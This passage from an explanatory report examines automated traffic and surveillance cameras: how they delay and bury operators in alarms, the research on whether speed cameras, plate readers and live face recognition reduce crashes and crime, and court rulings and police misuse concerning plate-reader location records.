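A chain has more work to do when its first step finds more objects. City Sentinel shows how quickly this adds up. Shabir and colleagues report that on their graphics card, the object detector takes 12 milliseconds per frame, the face module 18 milliseconds per face, and the plate reader 74 milliseconds per plate. If the card does these jobs one after another, the time for a frame in milliseconds is:

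time = 12 + (18 × faces) + (74 × plates)

A frame with one face and one plate takes 104 milliseconds, the same as the measured full cycle. A frame with 30 faces and four plates would take 848 milliseconds. If the camera supplied ten such frames a second, the chain would need about 8.5 seconds to process each second of video. After one minute of video, it would be seven and a half minutes behind.

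A slow step can also hold up the faster steps before it, because they must stop when the queue between them is full. To avoid this, many systems drop frames. In the example, the chain would have to drop about 88 percent of them to keep up. Its alarms would then be current, but a gun visible for one second would appear in about one processed frame instead of ten. A system that waits for several frames before raising an alarm might miss the gun.

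Dumitru and Spînu reduce the delay by running their detectors in parallel, so the weapon detector doesn't wait for the face module. The detectors still share one graphics card, and each drops incoming frames when its queue is full. Fight alarms take longer because the fight detection model produces a result only about every two seconds.

Crowds can overload such chains, and Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that manipulated images can too, although most of the chains they tested used untrained models.

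In a search for a missing child, a few seconds of computing time hardly matter, but a backlog of several minutes does. A child who walks one metre per second could be 450 metres away after seven and a half minutes. Doubling the delay quadruples the area to search, because the area grows with the square of the distance. Skipping the human check saves time, but a false match could then send people after the wrong child.

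### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may start to respond slowly or carelessly, an effect known as alarm fatigue. In Baltimore County, someone who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right not to call the police more than 99 percent of the time, but would have missed every real gun.

Some users turn the system off because of false alerts. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania disabled a weapons detector it was helping to train, because the detector kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). That detector uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras, but operators of camera systems face the same problem with false alerts.

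There is little direct evidence about people who review gun alerts. Dumitru and Spînu cite studies in which people who monitored video continuously became much worse at noticing events after a fairly short time. Those studies concern long periods of watching, which automatic alarms are supposed to make unnecessary. The Maryland Center for School Safety warns that staff who run walk-through detectors alongside other duties may become tired and less vigilant, but it did not measure these effects.

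In the Kenwood case, the principal took the alarm seriously but overlooked its cancellation, which does not fit the usual pattern. The inspector general attributed this to how the alert appeared on a phone, though frequent messages may also have contributed, since principals receive both alerts and cancellations.

Having the vendor check alerts first reduces the work for schools. Baltimore County set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, which left school staff with only 4 of every 100 flags to review. The vendor's staff still have to look at the pictures from all 100, and they can get tired too.

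After an alarm, Dumitru and Spînu's system suppresses further alarms about the same subject at the same camera for a set time. It is supposed to treat a knife and a pistol as separate subjects, but its detector has only one category, "weapon". A pistol that appeared shortly after a knife might therefore not set off a new alarm.

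## Measured benefits for road safety and crime

Speed cameras prevent crashes and injuries, and dozens of studies from many countries support this. The evidence that plate readers or live face recognition reduce crime is much weaker, although both help police find some wanted people and stolen cars. These effects are hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the cameras.

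### How much speed cameras help

The College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, a summary for British police, draws on a review of 51 studies. Compared with sites without cameras, average speed fell by 7 percent at camera sites, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 52 percent. Collisions fell by 19 percent, collisions with injuries by 18 percent, and severe or fatal collisions by 21 percent.

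Studies that measure only speed fit these results. Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, reviewed 94 studies and pooled the 13 with suitable data. On average, traffic was 7.57 kilometres per hour slower where there were cameras. They cite a World Health Organization estimate that each extra kilometre per hour raises the risk of an injury crash by about 3 percent. Slowing traffic by 7.57 kilometres per hour should therefore reduce injury crashes by:

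1 − 1 / 1.03^7.57 ≈ 20%

That is close to the 18 percent in the crash studies, which makes it more believable that the cameras themselves caused the improvement. However, individual roads differed widely from the average, and a few studies found that traffic got faster.

Many drivers brake just before a camera and accelerate again after it, which researchers call the "kangaroo jump". Some then drive faster than they did before the camera was installed. The jump is less common where several cameras stand close together. Systems that time a car between two cameras should also discourage it, because speeding up after the first camera raises the car's average speed.

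Cameras can also slow traffic on nearby roads. Li and colleagues cite results from Seattle, where injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists fell by 18 percent at 17 camera sites and by 5 percent on 100 neighbouring stretches of road. Researchers who use such roads as the comparison group will underestimate the cameras' effect.

New York City reported that speeding at fixed cameras in 750 school zones had dropped by 73 percent by December 2021. This shows that drivers slowed down at the cameras, but not how many crashes that prevented. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), a study of the city's cameras, criticises many earlier evaluations for finding only correlations.

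### Junctions chosen after a bad year

Cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. At some of those places, the number of crashes was high by chance and would have fallen even without cameras, an effect known as regression to the mean.

If 1,000 equally dangerous junctions average four injury crashes each per year, about 51 of them will have eight or more in a given year by chance alone, and those 51 will average 8.7. If the city then installs cameras at those 51 junctions, they will probably average four crashes the next year, a fall of 54 percent, even if the cameras have no effect.

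Researchers can reduce the problem by using several years of earlier data, or by comparing the junctions with others that had equally bad years but got no camera. Many don't. For Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, this was one of several weaknesses in the research on red-light cameras. They reviewed 38 studies, mostly from the United States and Australia, and rated only 13 as having a low or moderate risk of bias. Their pooled results were:

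| Type of crash | Change with cameras | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −2% | −9% to +7% |
| All crashes with injuries | −20% | −32% to −5% |
| Right-angle crashes | −24% | −35% to −10% |
| Right-angle crashes with injuries | −29% | −42% to −14% |
| Rear-end crashes | +19% | +9% to +31% |
| Rear-end crashes with injuries | −1% | −20% to +23% |

With a camera at the junction, fewer drivers run the red light and hit a car from the side, but more brake suddenly and are hit from behind. If a group of junctions had 100 crashes of each type, a 24% fall in right-angle crashes and a 19% rise in rear-end crashes would leave 76 and 119, so the total would barely change. Injuries would probably fall, because the additional rear-end crashes seem to be mostly minor.

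The true benefit is probably smaller than the figures in the table. Reductions in right-angle crashes with injuries tended to be smaller in studies that allowed for regression to the mean. The fall in right-angle crashes was not statistically significant in the studies that best accounted for other differences between junctions.

Cities can also reduce red-light running without identifying anyone. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which longer yellow lights were associated with 36 percent fewer violations. Three studies of cameras found reductions of 44 to 61 percent, but one was too imprecise to rule out an increase.

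None of these reviews covers cameras that detect phone use through windscreens, so the percentages they report may not apply to such cameras. If these cameras catch fewer drivers each year, phone use at those sites has probably fallen, but drivers may also have learned to hold their phones lower. Measuring the safety benefit would require crash data from similar roads with and without the cameras.

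### Early evidence on plate readers

San Francisco's police credit plate readers with much of the city's fall in car crime. According to NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026), car thefts in the first eight months of 2026 were almost 59 percent below the same months of 2022, and break-ins were down by more than 82 percent. But the city had appointed a tougher prosecutor in 2022, and police had added patrols and bait cars in 2023, before the first Flock cameras arrived in March 2024. The cameras may have helped, but comparing two years in one city can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

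Flock Safety once said its technology was instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Koebler (2024) reported in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that a researcher who had overseen the study behind this figure was now questioning how it was done. In a more recent company survey of nearly 700 police agencies, more than 40 percent of those using Flock said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Those recoveries may include vehicles that police would have found without the cameras.

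Randomised experiments avoid this problem because they assign the technology to places at random. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes two experiments with plate readers on police cars.

Lum and colleagues tested police patrols with plate readers in Northern Virginia in 2010 and published the results in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011). They randomly chose 15 of 30 car-theft hot spots for the patrols, while the other 15 kept their usual policing. In the 30 days after the patrols ended, neither car theft nor crime generally differed significantly between the two groups. Only four officers took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

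In *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), Taylor, Koper and Woods compared police patrols on 117 routes in Mesa, Arizona, where thieves often drove stolen cars. A specialist car-theft unit used plate readers on 45 routes and checked plates by hand on another 45, while the remaining 27 had ordinary patrols. Since the same unit patrolled both sets of 45 routes, comparing them isolates the effect of the readers. Police recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests with the readers, but the number of thefts did not differ significantly. CrimeSolutions rates the technology "Ineffective" at reducing crime.

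Results from readers on patrol cars may not apply to modern networks of fixed cameras, which can watch a road all day. The first studies of fixed cameras were not encouraging either. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in a city that the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* identifies as Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after police expanded their network, but the city had started another crime programme in the same month.

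### Car theft in 216 places

The largest study so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers. They obtained the dates on which 216 police agencies switched on their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023, and compared crime in those places with crime in places where the police installed none in that period. Their data included 3,108 agencies without the cameras, and they write in City Journal that about 1,800 of these served as the comparison group because they were in the same population range.

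The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in places that got cameras with the change elsewhere over the same months:

effect = (thefts after ÷ thefts before, with cameras) ÷ (thefts after ÷ thefts before, without cameras) − 1

Suppose monthly thefts went from 100 to 98 in towns with cameras and from 100 to 110 in similar towns without them. The effect would be 0.98 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about −11 percent, even though thefts in the towns with cameras fell by only 2 percent. This approach removes permanent differences between towns and national changes that affect all of them equally. Car theft rose sharply across the United States after 2019, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

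West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, a critique for the Institute for Justice, lists the main results for the first year:

| Outcome | Estimated change | Trend before the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | −11% | Already falling for four months |
| Thefts relative to other property crime | −5.2% | Similar to places without cameras |
| Share of thefts that led to an arrest | +15.9% | Already rising for three months |

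Among the stolen cars that police recovered, the typical recovery came about seven hours (0.28 days) sooner. There was no improvement when all stolen cars were counted. Mourtgos and Adams suggest this is likely because a camera helps only if it is working, the stolen car passes it with a readable plate already on a hotlist, and an officer is free to respond. Owners find many stolen cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

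Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports that arrests rose 15.9 percent, but this figure measures arrests per theft. Nationally, about 82 of every 1,000 reported car thefts led to an arrest in 2023. If thefts fell 11 percent and the arrest rate rose 15.9 percent, those 1,000 thefts and 82 arrests would become 890 thefts and about 85 arrests, so the number of arrests would hardly change. This calculation combines two separate estimates and is only approximate.

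### Trends that began too early

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the cameras, thefts in both groups of places would have followed the same trend. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the trends matched before the cameras were installed.

Car theft and arrests both began to change before the cameras' recorded installation dates. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that the early rise in arrests "prevents precise attribution to the cameras". They suggest that police may have been preparing for the cameras or testing a few of them, or that the recorded dates may be wrong. In those cases, the cameras' effect began earlier than the data shows. They also suggest that the cameras may have been part of a wider campaign against car theft, which would then account for some of the change. The data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

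West points out that thefts also began to fall too early, and that a police campaign could explain both trends, because more arrests may deter thieves. Mourtgos and Adams argue in City Journal that the fall in thefts lasted all year, which suggests that cameras rather than publicity caused it. That is a reasonable argument against a temporary effect from publicity alone, but a police campaign can also last a year.

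The 5.2 percent figure is more convincing because the earlier trends were similar, and West accepts that it could be credible evidence of a smaller effect. If thefts fell by 11 percent and their ratio to other property crime fell by 5.2 percent, then other property crime fell by about 6 percent (0.89 ÷ 0.948 is about 0.94). About half of the decline in car theft may therefore have been part of a broader fall in property crime. But the Reason Foundation reports that the change in other property crime was not statistically significant, and combining the two estimates this way may not be valid.

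The result also depends on how much weight each agency gets. Reason quotes West's finding that the 11 percent drop appears when agencies with more car theft get more weight. When agencies are weighted equally or by population, there is no statistically significant change. Weighting by theft helps to estimate the total number of thefts prevented, while weighting agencies equally shows what a typical police department can expect.

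Flock concludes that cameras help most where car theft is worst. This is plausible, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because places that buy cameras when thefts are unusually high are likely to see fewer thefts afterwards even without them. West adds that the pandemic and a social media trend for stealing Kia and Hyundai cars may have made thefts rise and fall at different times in different places.

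Both sides have an interest in the answer. Flock supplied the installation dates but says it neither paid for the research nor influenced the results, and the Institute for Justice campaigns for limits on plate readers. West's main objections rest on numbers that Mourtgos and Adams published themselves. Fixed plate readers may well reduce car theft where it is common, but an estimate of 5 percent is easier to defend than one of 11 percent, and the true effect could be close to zero. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes another study of fixed cameras, in several large police agencies, which may narrow the range.

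### What the London arrests were for

London's Metropolitan Police says it made 962 arrests using live face recognition in the year to September 2025. It describes the people arrested as wanted by police or the courts, or in breach of court conditions. According to the force, over a quarter of the arrests involved people linked to violence against women and girls, including suspects in cases of rape, strangulation and domestic abuse.

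By then, the cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned. These arrests are a benefit, and some would probably not have happened without the cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, for example, the cameras picked out a man who had been wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman.

Other arrests are harder to credit to the technology. Police might soon have found some of these people at home or at work, and the officers standing by the cameras could have made arrests elsewhere. The force says the system saves officers' time, but a fair test would compare officer hours per arrest with and without the cameras.

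Cameras can also lead to arrests for breaking court conditions by identifying people whom officers then check for breaches. One registered sex offender was on a watchlist so that officers could check whether he was obeying a court order. When a camera in Lewisham identified him, officers found that he was using a private browsing app that hid his search history. He was later sentenced to 20 months in prison. At the carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had broken their conditions.

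### Croydon without a comparison

From October 2025 to March 2026, police in Croydon used live facial recognition cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), 24 operations led to 173 arrests, including 37 for breaking court conditions. One woman arrested had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were 21 percent lower.

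Comparing the same months of two years accounts for seasonal changes, but the force did not publish figures for a similar area without the cameras. If crime in comparable town centres fell by 6 percent over the same period, the additional fall in Croydon would be about 5 percent (0.895 ÷ 0.94 is about 0.95). If it fell by 10.5 percent, as it did in Croydon, there would be no additional fall. Figures for Croydon's high street over several earlier years would also show whether crime was already declining.

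Croydon was a difficult place to test the cameras' effect on crime. Police chose it because it was a crime hotspot, so regression to the mean could account for some of the improvement. They also chose it because earlier face recognition operations there had gone well. If any of those operations took place in the previous winter, the 10.5 percent figure comes from comparing two periods that both had face recognition.

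The cameras were also off most of the time. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 101 hours, roughly 2 percent of the six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime if the people arrested would otherwise have committed many more offences, or if potential offenders stayed away. Police say that 61 percent of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, which fits the first explanation. But officers were on the street whenever the cameras were on, and their presence may itself have deterred crime.

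A better test would randomly assign cameras to some of several similar high streets, with the same number of officers on every street to separate the effect of the technology from that of the police presence. The arrest figures are informative, but a fall in crime at a single site, with no comparison, is weak evidence that the cameras work.

### Displaced crime, wrongful stops and cost

Thieves who avoid a town with cameras may steal cars in the next one. If that town is in the comparison group, the cameras will look more effective than they are. Suppose two towns each have 100 thefts, and cameras in one of them push five thefts into the other. The first now has 95 and the second 105, so a difference-in-differences analysis would show a fall of about 10 percent, although the total number of thefts has not changed.

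There is some evidence that patrols displace crime. The Reason Foundation describes a 2013 study by Koper, Taylor and Woods in which drug crime fell on routes that police had patrolled with plate readers but rose on routes where they had checked plates by hand. Crime may have moved from the first set of routes to the second. Mourtgos and Adams studied whole police agencies, so their estimate includes thefts that moved within a town, but thefts that moved to another town could still distort it.

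Studies of car theft also leave out the innocent drivers whom police stop after an alert. Mourtgos and Adams say they did not measure the drawbacks of plate readers, including misuse by officers. If police in the 216 places reported their wrongful stops, a city could compare them with the thefts prevented. Evaluations of traffic cameras likewise count crashes but generally not wrongful fines.

Costs are best documented for speed cameras. Li and colleagues cite New York City figures of roughly $120,000 to buy and install one and over $150,000 to run it for five years, or at least $54,000 a year in total. The College of Policing reports that the benefits of speed camera programmes were at least three times their costs in the studies that calculated a ratio. Cohn and colleagues found that red-light cameras tended to cost more than they brought in, although critics often describe them as a way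 to raise money.

The cost of preventing a car theft with plate readers depends heavily on how common car theft is. The typical agency in Mourtgos and Adams's study had 23 cameras after a year. At an assumed $3,000 per camera per year, these would cost $69,000 annually. In a town with 400 car thefts a year, an 11 percent reduction would prevent 44 thefts at about $1,600 each, while a 5.2 percent reduction would prevent about 21 at $3,300 each. In a town with 40 car thefts a year, even an 11 percent reduction would prevent only four or five, at nearly $16,000 each, which is more than many stolen cars are worth.

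## Movement records and the loss of privacy

A plate reader that helps police find a stolen car also records all the other cars that pass it. Over time, those records show where people drive and when. Even accurate records can do harm, because a police officer, a former husband or a hacker can use them to find out where someone sleeps, prays and sees a doctor.

### How sightings add up

The usual case against collecting such records is the aggregation argument, which lawyers also call the mosaic theory. It has three premises and a conclusion:

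1. One sighting of a car on a public road reveals very little.
2. Many sightings of the same car can reveal where its driver lives, worships and gets medical treatment, and who the driver's friends are.
3. Cameras and software make it almost free to collect and search these sightings.
4. A collection of sightings can therefore invade someone's privacy even though no single sighting does.

In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that anyone who knows all of a man's travels can work out whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is having hospital treatment. Research on phone records supports this reasoning. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, examined 15 months of location data from 1.5 million people. Four points, each consisting of an hour and the nearest phone antenna, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. A unique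 pattern does not by itself reveal a person's name, but a number plate can be traced to a name through the vehicle register.

Defenders of plate readers reply that nobody can expect a plate to be secret, because the law requires drivers to display it. People who make the aggregation argument accept this, but object to combining the sightings. A driver shows the plate to other people on the same street, who do not normally combine what they saw with what others saw last week.

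Following a car can reveal the same things as plate records, but it is expensive. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that following a car covertly costs about $275 an hour, or roughly $185,000 for 28 days around the clock. A GPS tracker costs about 36 cents an hour over the same period. Plate readers are cheaper still. The R Street Institute puts Flock's network at over 120,000 cameras. At an assumed $3,000 per camera per year, they would cost $30 million a month and make more than 20 billion scans, which is about 0.15 cents per scan. Because following a car is so expensive, police do it only when they have a reason to suspect someone. Plate readers are cheap enough to record everyone, so police can choose a suspect later and look up where that person's car was scanned last month, which an officer could not learn by starting to follow it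 now.

Cameras that cover only some roads can still reveal a driver's habits, because people repeat their trips. Suppose a driver goes to the same mosque every week and each trip has a 10 percent chance of passing a camera. The chance that a camera records at least one of the 52 trips in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵², or about 99.6 percent. If the police delete records after a month, the records cover only about four trips, and the chance falls to 34 percent. The time between sightings can also reveal a stop. If a car takes 45 minutes to cover a five-minute drive between two cameras, it probably stopped for about 40 minutes. If the only places to stop on the way are a clinic and a petrol station, the driver may have visited either one.

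Some critics accept the premises but not the conclusion. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts would struggle to say how much surveillance is too much. An officer needs to know before searching the records whether 5, 10 or 30 days of them are allowed. The difficulty is real, but it does not show that large collections are harmless, since a thousand sightings reveal things that ten do not, even if no particular sighting makes the difference.

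### Three mornings in a car park

Passengers have no plate, but a chain that stores faces and plates with a camera and a time, as City Sentinel does, can connect them to one. Suppose a camera at a station car park knows the faces of 500 regular users. An operator looks up the plate AB51OXY, which belongs to a woman named Anna Reed, and asks which faces appeared within the same two minutes:

| Morning | Plate read at | Faces that have matched on every morning so far |
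|---|---|---|
| Monday | 08:31 | Anna Reed, Ben Cole and 17 others |
| Tuesday | 08:29 | Anna Reed, Ben Cole and 1 other |
| Wednesday | 08:34 | Anna Reed and Ben Cole |

If each user arrives at a random moment between eight and nine o'clock, the chance of arriving in the same two minutes as the car is 1 in 30, so about 17 of the 500 users will match the car by coincidence on Monday. The chance of matching on two mornings is 1 in 900, or about half a person on average among the 500, and the chance of matching on three is 1 in 27,000. Ben Cole's match on all three mornings, Monday to Wednesday, is therefore almost certainly not a coincidence.

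From now on, every sighting of Anna's car is also a clue to where Ben is, even if he doesn't own a car and has never walked past a plate reader. If a camera that reads only plates records the car outside a cancer clinic, the operator has reason to wonder about the health of both Anna and Ben.

The method also wrongly links people who don't know each other. People don't arrive at random, so two strangers who catch the 08:40 train every day will match just as well as a couple who share a car.

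### From GPS trackers to phone records

American judges have considered the aggregation argument under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If looking something up counts as a "search", police usually need a warrant, which requires probable cause; otherwise they need no reason. Since 1967 the main test for a search has been whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

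In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a car, and the Supreme Court held that drivers generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The justices left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would be different. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a car for 28 days. The Court based its decision on the police's trespass on the car, but five justices also thought that such tracking was a search even without the trespass.

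*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned seven days of phone records that police had obtained for a robbery suspect. The records placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Root (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* that the Court also rejected the idea that going out in public means giving up all protection.

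In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police had used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the bank. The first list contained 19 unnamed users. Officers narrowed it to nine, for whom they received two hours of data, and then to three, whose names Google supplied, including Okello Chatrie. Five justices joined an opinion rejecting the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far", and a sixth agreed with the result for other reasons. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

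Both sides of the dispute over plate readers can use these cases. The U.S. Supreme Court has stressed that people leave their cars but carry their phones all the time, even into homes and doctors' offices, where a roadside camera cannot track them. But the reasoning about phones developed from a case about a car. *Chatrie* also weakens Kerr's objection, at least for phones, because courts no longer have to count the days of tracking. If judges applied *Chatrie* fully to plate readers, looking up even a short period of someone's travels could require a warrant.

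### Courts that upheld plate readers

So far, judges have mostly sided with the police. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) describes challenges to the cameras as "almost uniformly unsuccessful". In October 2026, a judge dismissed one of them, a suit against San Jose's cameras under California's constitution.

The best-known of these cases is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. Two drivers represented by the Institute for Justice sued the Virginia city over its Flock cameras and lost in January 2026. The judge ruled that using the cameras was not a search because they did not "blanket" the city and could not reconstruct all of the drivers' movements (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026, *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*). In *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*, a judge likewise found plate records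 less revealing than the phone records in *Carpenter*.

*License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* (Wheeler, 2026) and *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (Parsi, 2026) both criticise the decision. Wheeler is a crime analyst rather than a campaigner. He regularly works with police departments and was an expert witness for the Norfolk drivers. Parsi's article was published on the website of the advocacy group Secure Justice.

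The Norfolk judge was right that cameras record much less than phones. According to court filings that NBC News reported in 2025, the city's cameras logged one of the drivers, Lee Schmidt, 526 times between February 19 and July 2, 2025, and the other, Crystal Arrington, 849 times. The table compares this with the other cases, including Melissa Kyle's in Oklahoma, the first big defeat for the police:

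| Case | Locations recorded per day | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatrie*, Google data | About 720 | Yes |
| *Carpenter*, phone company data | About 101 | Yes |
| *Schmidt*, Arrington's car | About 6 | No |
| *Schmidt*, Schmidt's car | About 4 | No |
| *Kyle*, plate readers in several states | Just under 2 | Yes |

The drivers who lost in Norfolk were sighted more times per day than Kyle was, so the number of sightings does not explain the different results. The Norfolk drivers challenged a whole city's programme, whereas Kyle challenged one officer's search across several states. Her judge could also rely on *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided five months after the Norfolk ruling.

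### Melissa Kyle's month on the road

In May 2026, a Tulsa County deputy sheriff, Freddie Alaniz, was parked beside a highway when a driver named Kyle passed in an SUV with California plates. He looked up her plate in two databases and found more than 50 sightings from the past month. The R Street Institute reports that the sightings traced her route from Missouri through Oklahoma towards the California-Arizona border, and back. Alaniz stopped her, questioned her about the trip and searched the car, where he found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

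Alaniz had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the database search. Reason reports that he had not yet seen any violation. Meza (2026), in *Oklahoma federal judge rules Tulsa County deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated*, also says the search allegedly came first. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, instead says that Alaniz saw Kyle change lanes without signalling before he ran the search. Either way, the judge found that the California plate was the only basis for the search.

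On October 1, Judge Sara E. Hill ruled that the search violated the Fourth Amendment and threw out the drugs as evidence. She accepted that plate records are less detailed than phone records. But she reasoned that the Supreme Court protects phone records even though phones also move through places where other people can see their owners. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and considered plate readers a constitutional problem when police can catalogue someone's movements over a long period and use the records for any purpose.

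More than 50 sightings in a month may be quite ordinary. If Flock's cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month and the United States has fewer than 300 million registered vehicles, the average is at least about 67 scans per vehicle. Taxis, delivery vans and city commuters raise that average, so the typical car probably gets fewer. Still, a month-long record like Kyle's was not unusual in the database.

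MacLean and Zwillinger warn against reading too much into the decision. A search that covered fewer days or only one town might have led to a different result. Hill separately found that Alaniz had made the traffic stop last too long, so an appeals court could uphold the exclusion of the drugs without ruling on plate readers.

By October 7, the Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal. Flock expects them to appeal and Hill's ruling to be overturned. In late November, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) still mentioned only that expectation.

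Sanders also reports that a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, had just rejected Hill's reasoning. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex asked the court to exclude plate reader evidence, and Lewis refused. He held that the database gives only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, that it records only drivers who pass a camera, and that courts may not speculate about what Flock's system might do in future. The last point is sound. The first describes a single record well but does not answer the aggregation argument, which is about putting many snapshots in order. If the Alabama search returned only a few sightings, both judges could be right about their own cases.

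The law professor Matthew Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. That reading is optimistic for the cameras' opponents, since Hill herself acknowledged that nearly every court had ruled the other way. Higher courts may settle the matter soon, as appeals on plate readers are pending in the Fourth Circuit (*Schmidt*), the Fifth (*United States v. Brownlee*) and the Seventh (*Scholl*). Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes another in the Sixth, *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU are asking the court to require warrants.

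### Searches for another purpose

A warrant rule would limit what police can look up. It would do less about secondary use, which means using records for something other than their original purpose. Existing records can be put to new uses without installing more cameras.

Plate readers allowed for one purpose can come to be used for others, as in Oklahoma. State law there allows them only for checking whether drivers have insurance, according to state legislator Tom Gann (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Gann Studies License Plate Readers Impact on Privacy*, 2025). In September 2024, a county court agreed and excluded plate reader evidence from a criminal case, *State v. Ifabiyi* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court*, 2024). Less than two years later, Alaniz was searching for a car that had caught his attention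 because it came from California.

Some officers have used the cameras to follow people they know. A police chief in Georgia tracked his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to the Institute for Justice. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts. He allegedly ran over 10,000 searches for a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. A sheriff's office in Louisiana fired a deputy who had looked up his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, though she told investigators that she had known about it. The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers who had been accused of misusing plate readers or charged with it by August 2026, and 46 of the cases involved Flock's system. Officers can track a car this way from a desk without hiding a GPS tracker on it, so the victim has no device to find.

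In other cases, police have used the cameras for purposes that many people who accepted them did not have in mind. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had allegedly ended her own pregnancy. Sheriff Adam King said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers only wanted to get her to a hospital. The Institute for Justice says that her abusive partner requested the search. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation published in October 2025 show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, which is hard to reconcile with a simple search for a missing person.

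The use of plate readers for immigration enforcement has spread in a similar way. In May 2025, 404 Media reported from search logs that local police had run more than 4,000 searches for federal officers or with reasons that pointed to immigration. Federal agencies without direct access to Flock thus got results through local officers who had it, a practice that Cushing (2026) criticises in *license plate readers*. That August, Flock said it had paused pilot programmes with two federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection. In October 2025, University of Washington researchers reported that the Border Patrol had apparently been able to search the cameras of at least ten police departments in the state that had never explicitly agreed to it.

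Police chiefs do not always know who can see their data. Pflugerville, Texas, shut down its cameras in August 2026 after a resident learned through a records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the data.

### Tyler Murkerson's lawsuit

In October 2026, Tyler Murkerson, of Georgia, accused sheriff's deputies of using plate readers to punish him for going to court. His claims are still unproven. The dispute began in February 2023, when Coweta County deputies arrested him at a petrol station (Torpey, 2026, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him After He*). He says they forced him to the ground and used a Taser on him over a seat belt law that does not apply on private property. A court dismissed all the charges. In September 2024 he sued the sheriff and two deputies, and the parties settled or otherwise resolved that case in about August 2026.

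Murkerson then looked himself up on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that publishes search logs from public records requests. According to the logs, the sheriff's office searched for his Toyota Camry five times between May 4 and November 18, 2025, while his lawsuit was pending. Each search covered the camera networks of more than 6,000 agencies. The sheriff's office has disclosed details of only two of the searches, for which the officers gave the reasons "info" and "37". According to the complaint, one of the officers typed "37" for most of his searches and gave a case number in only four out of thousands.

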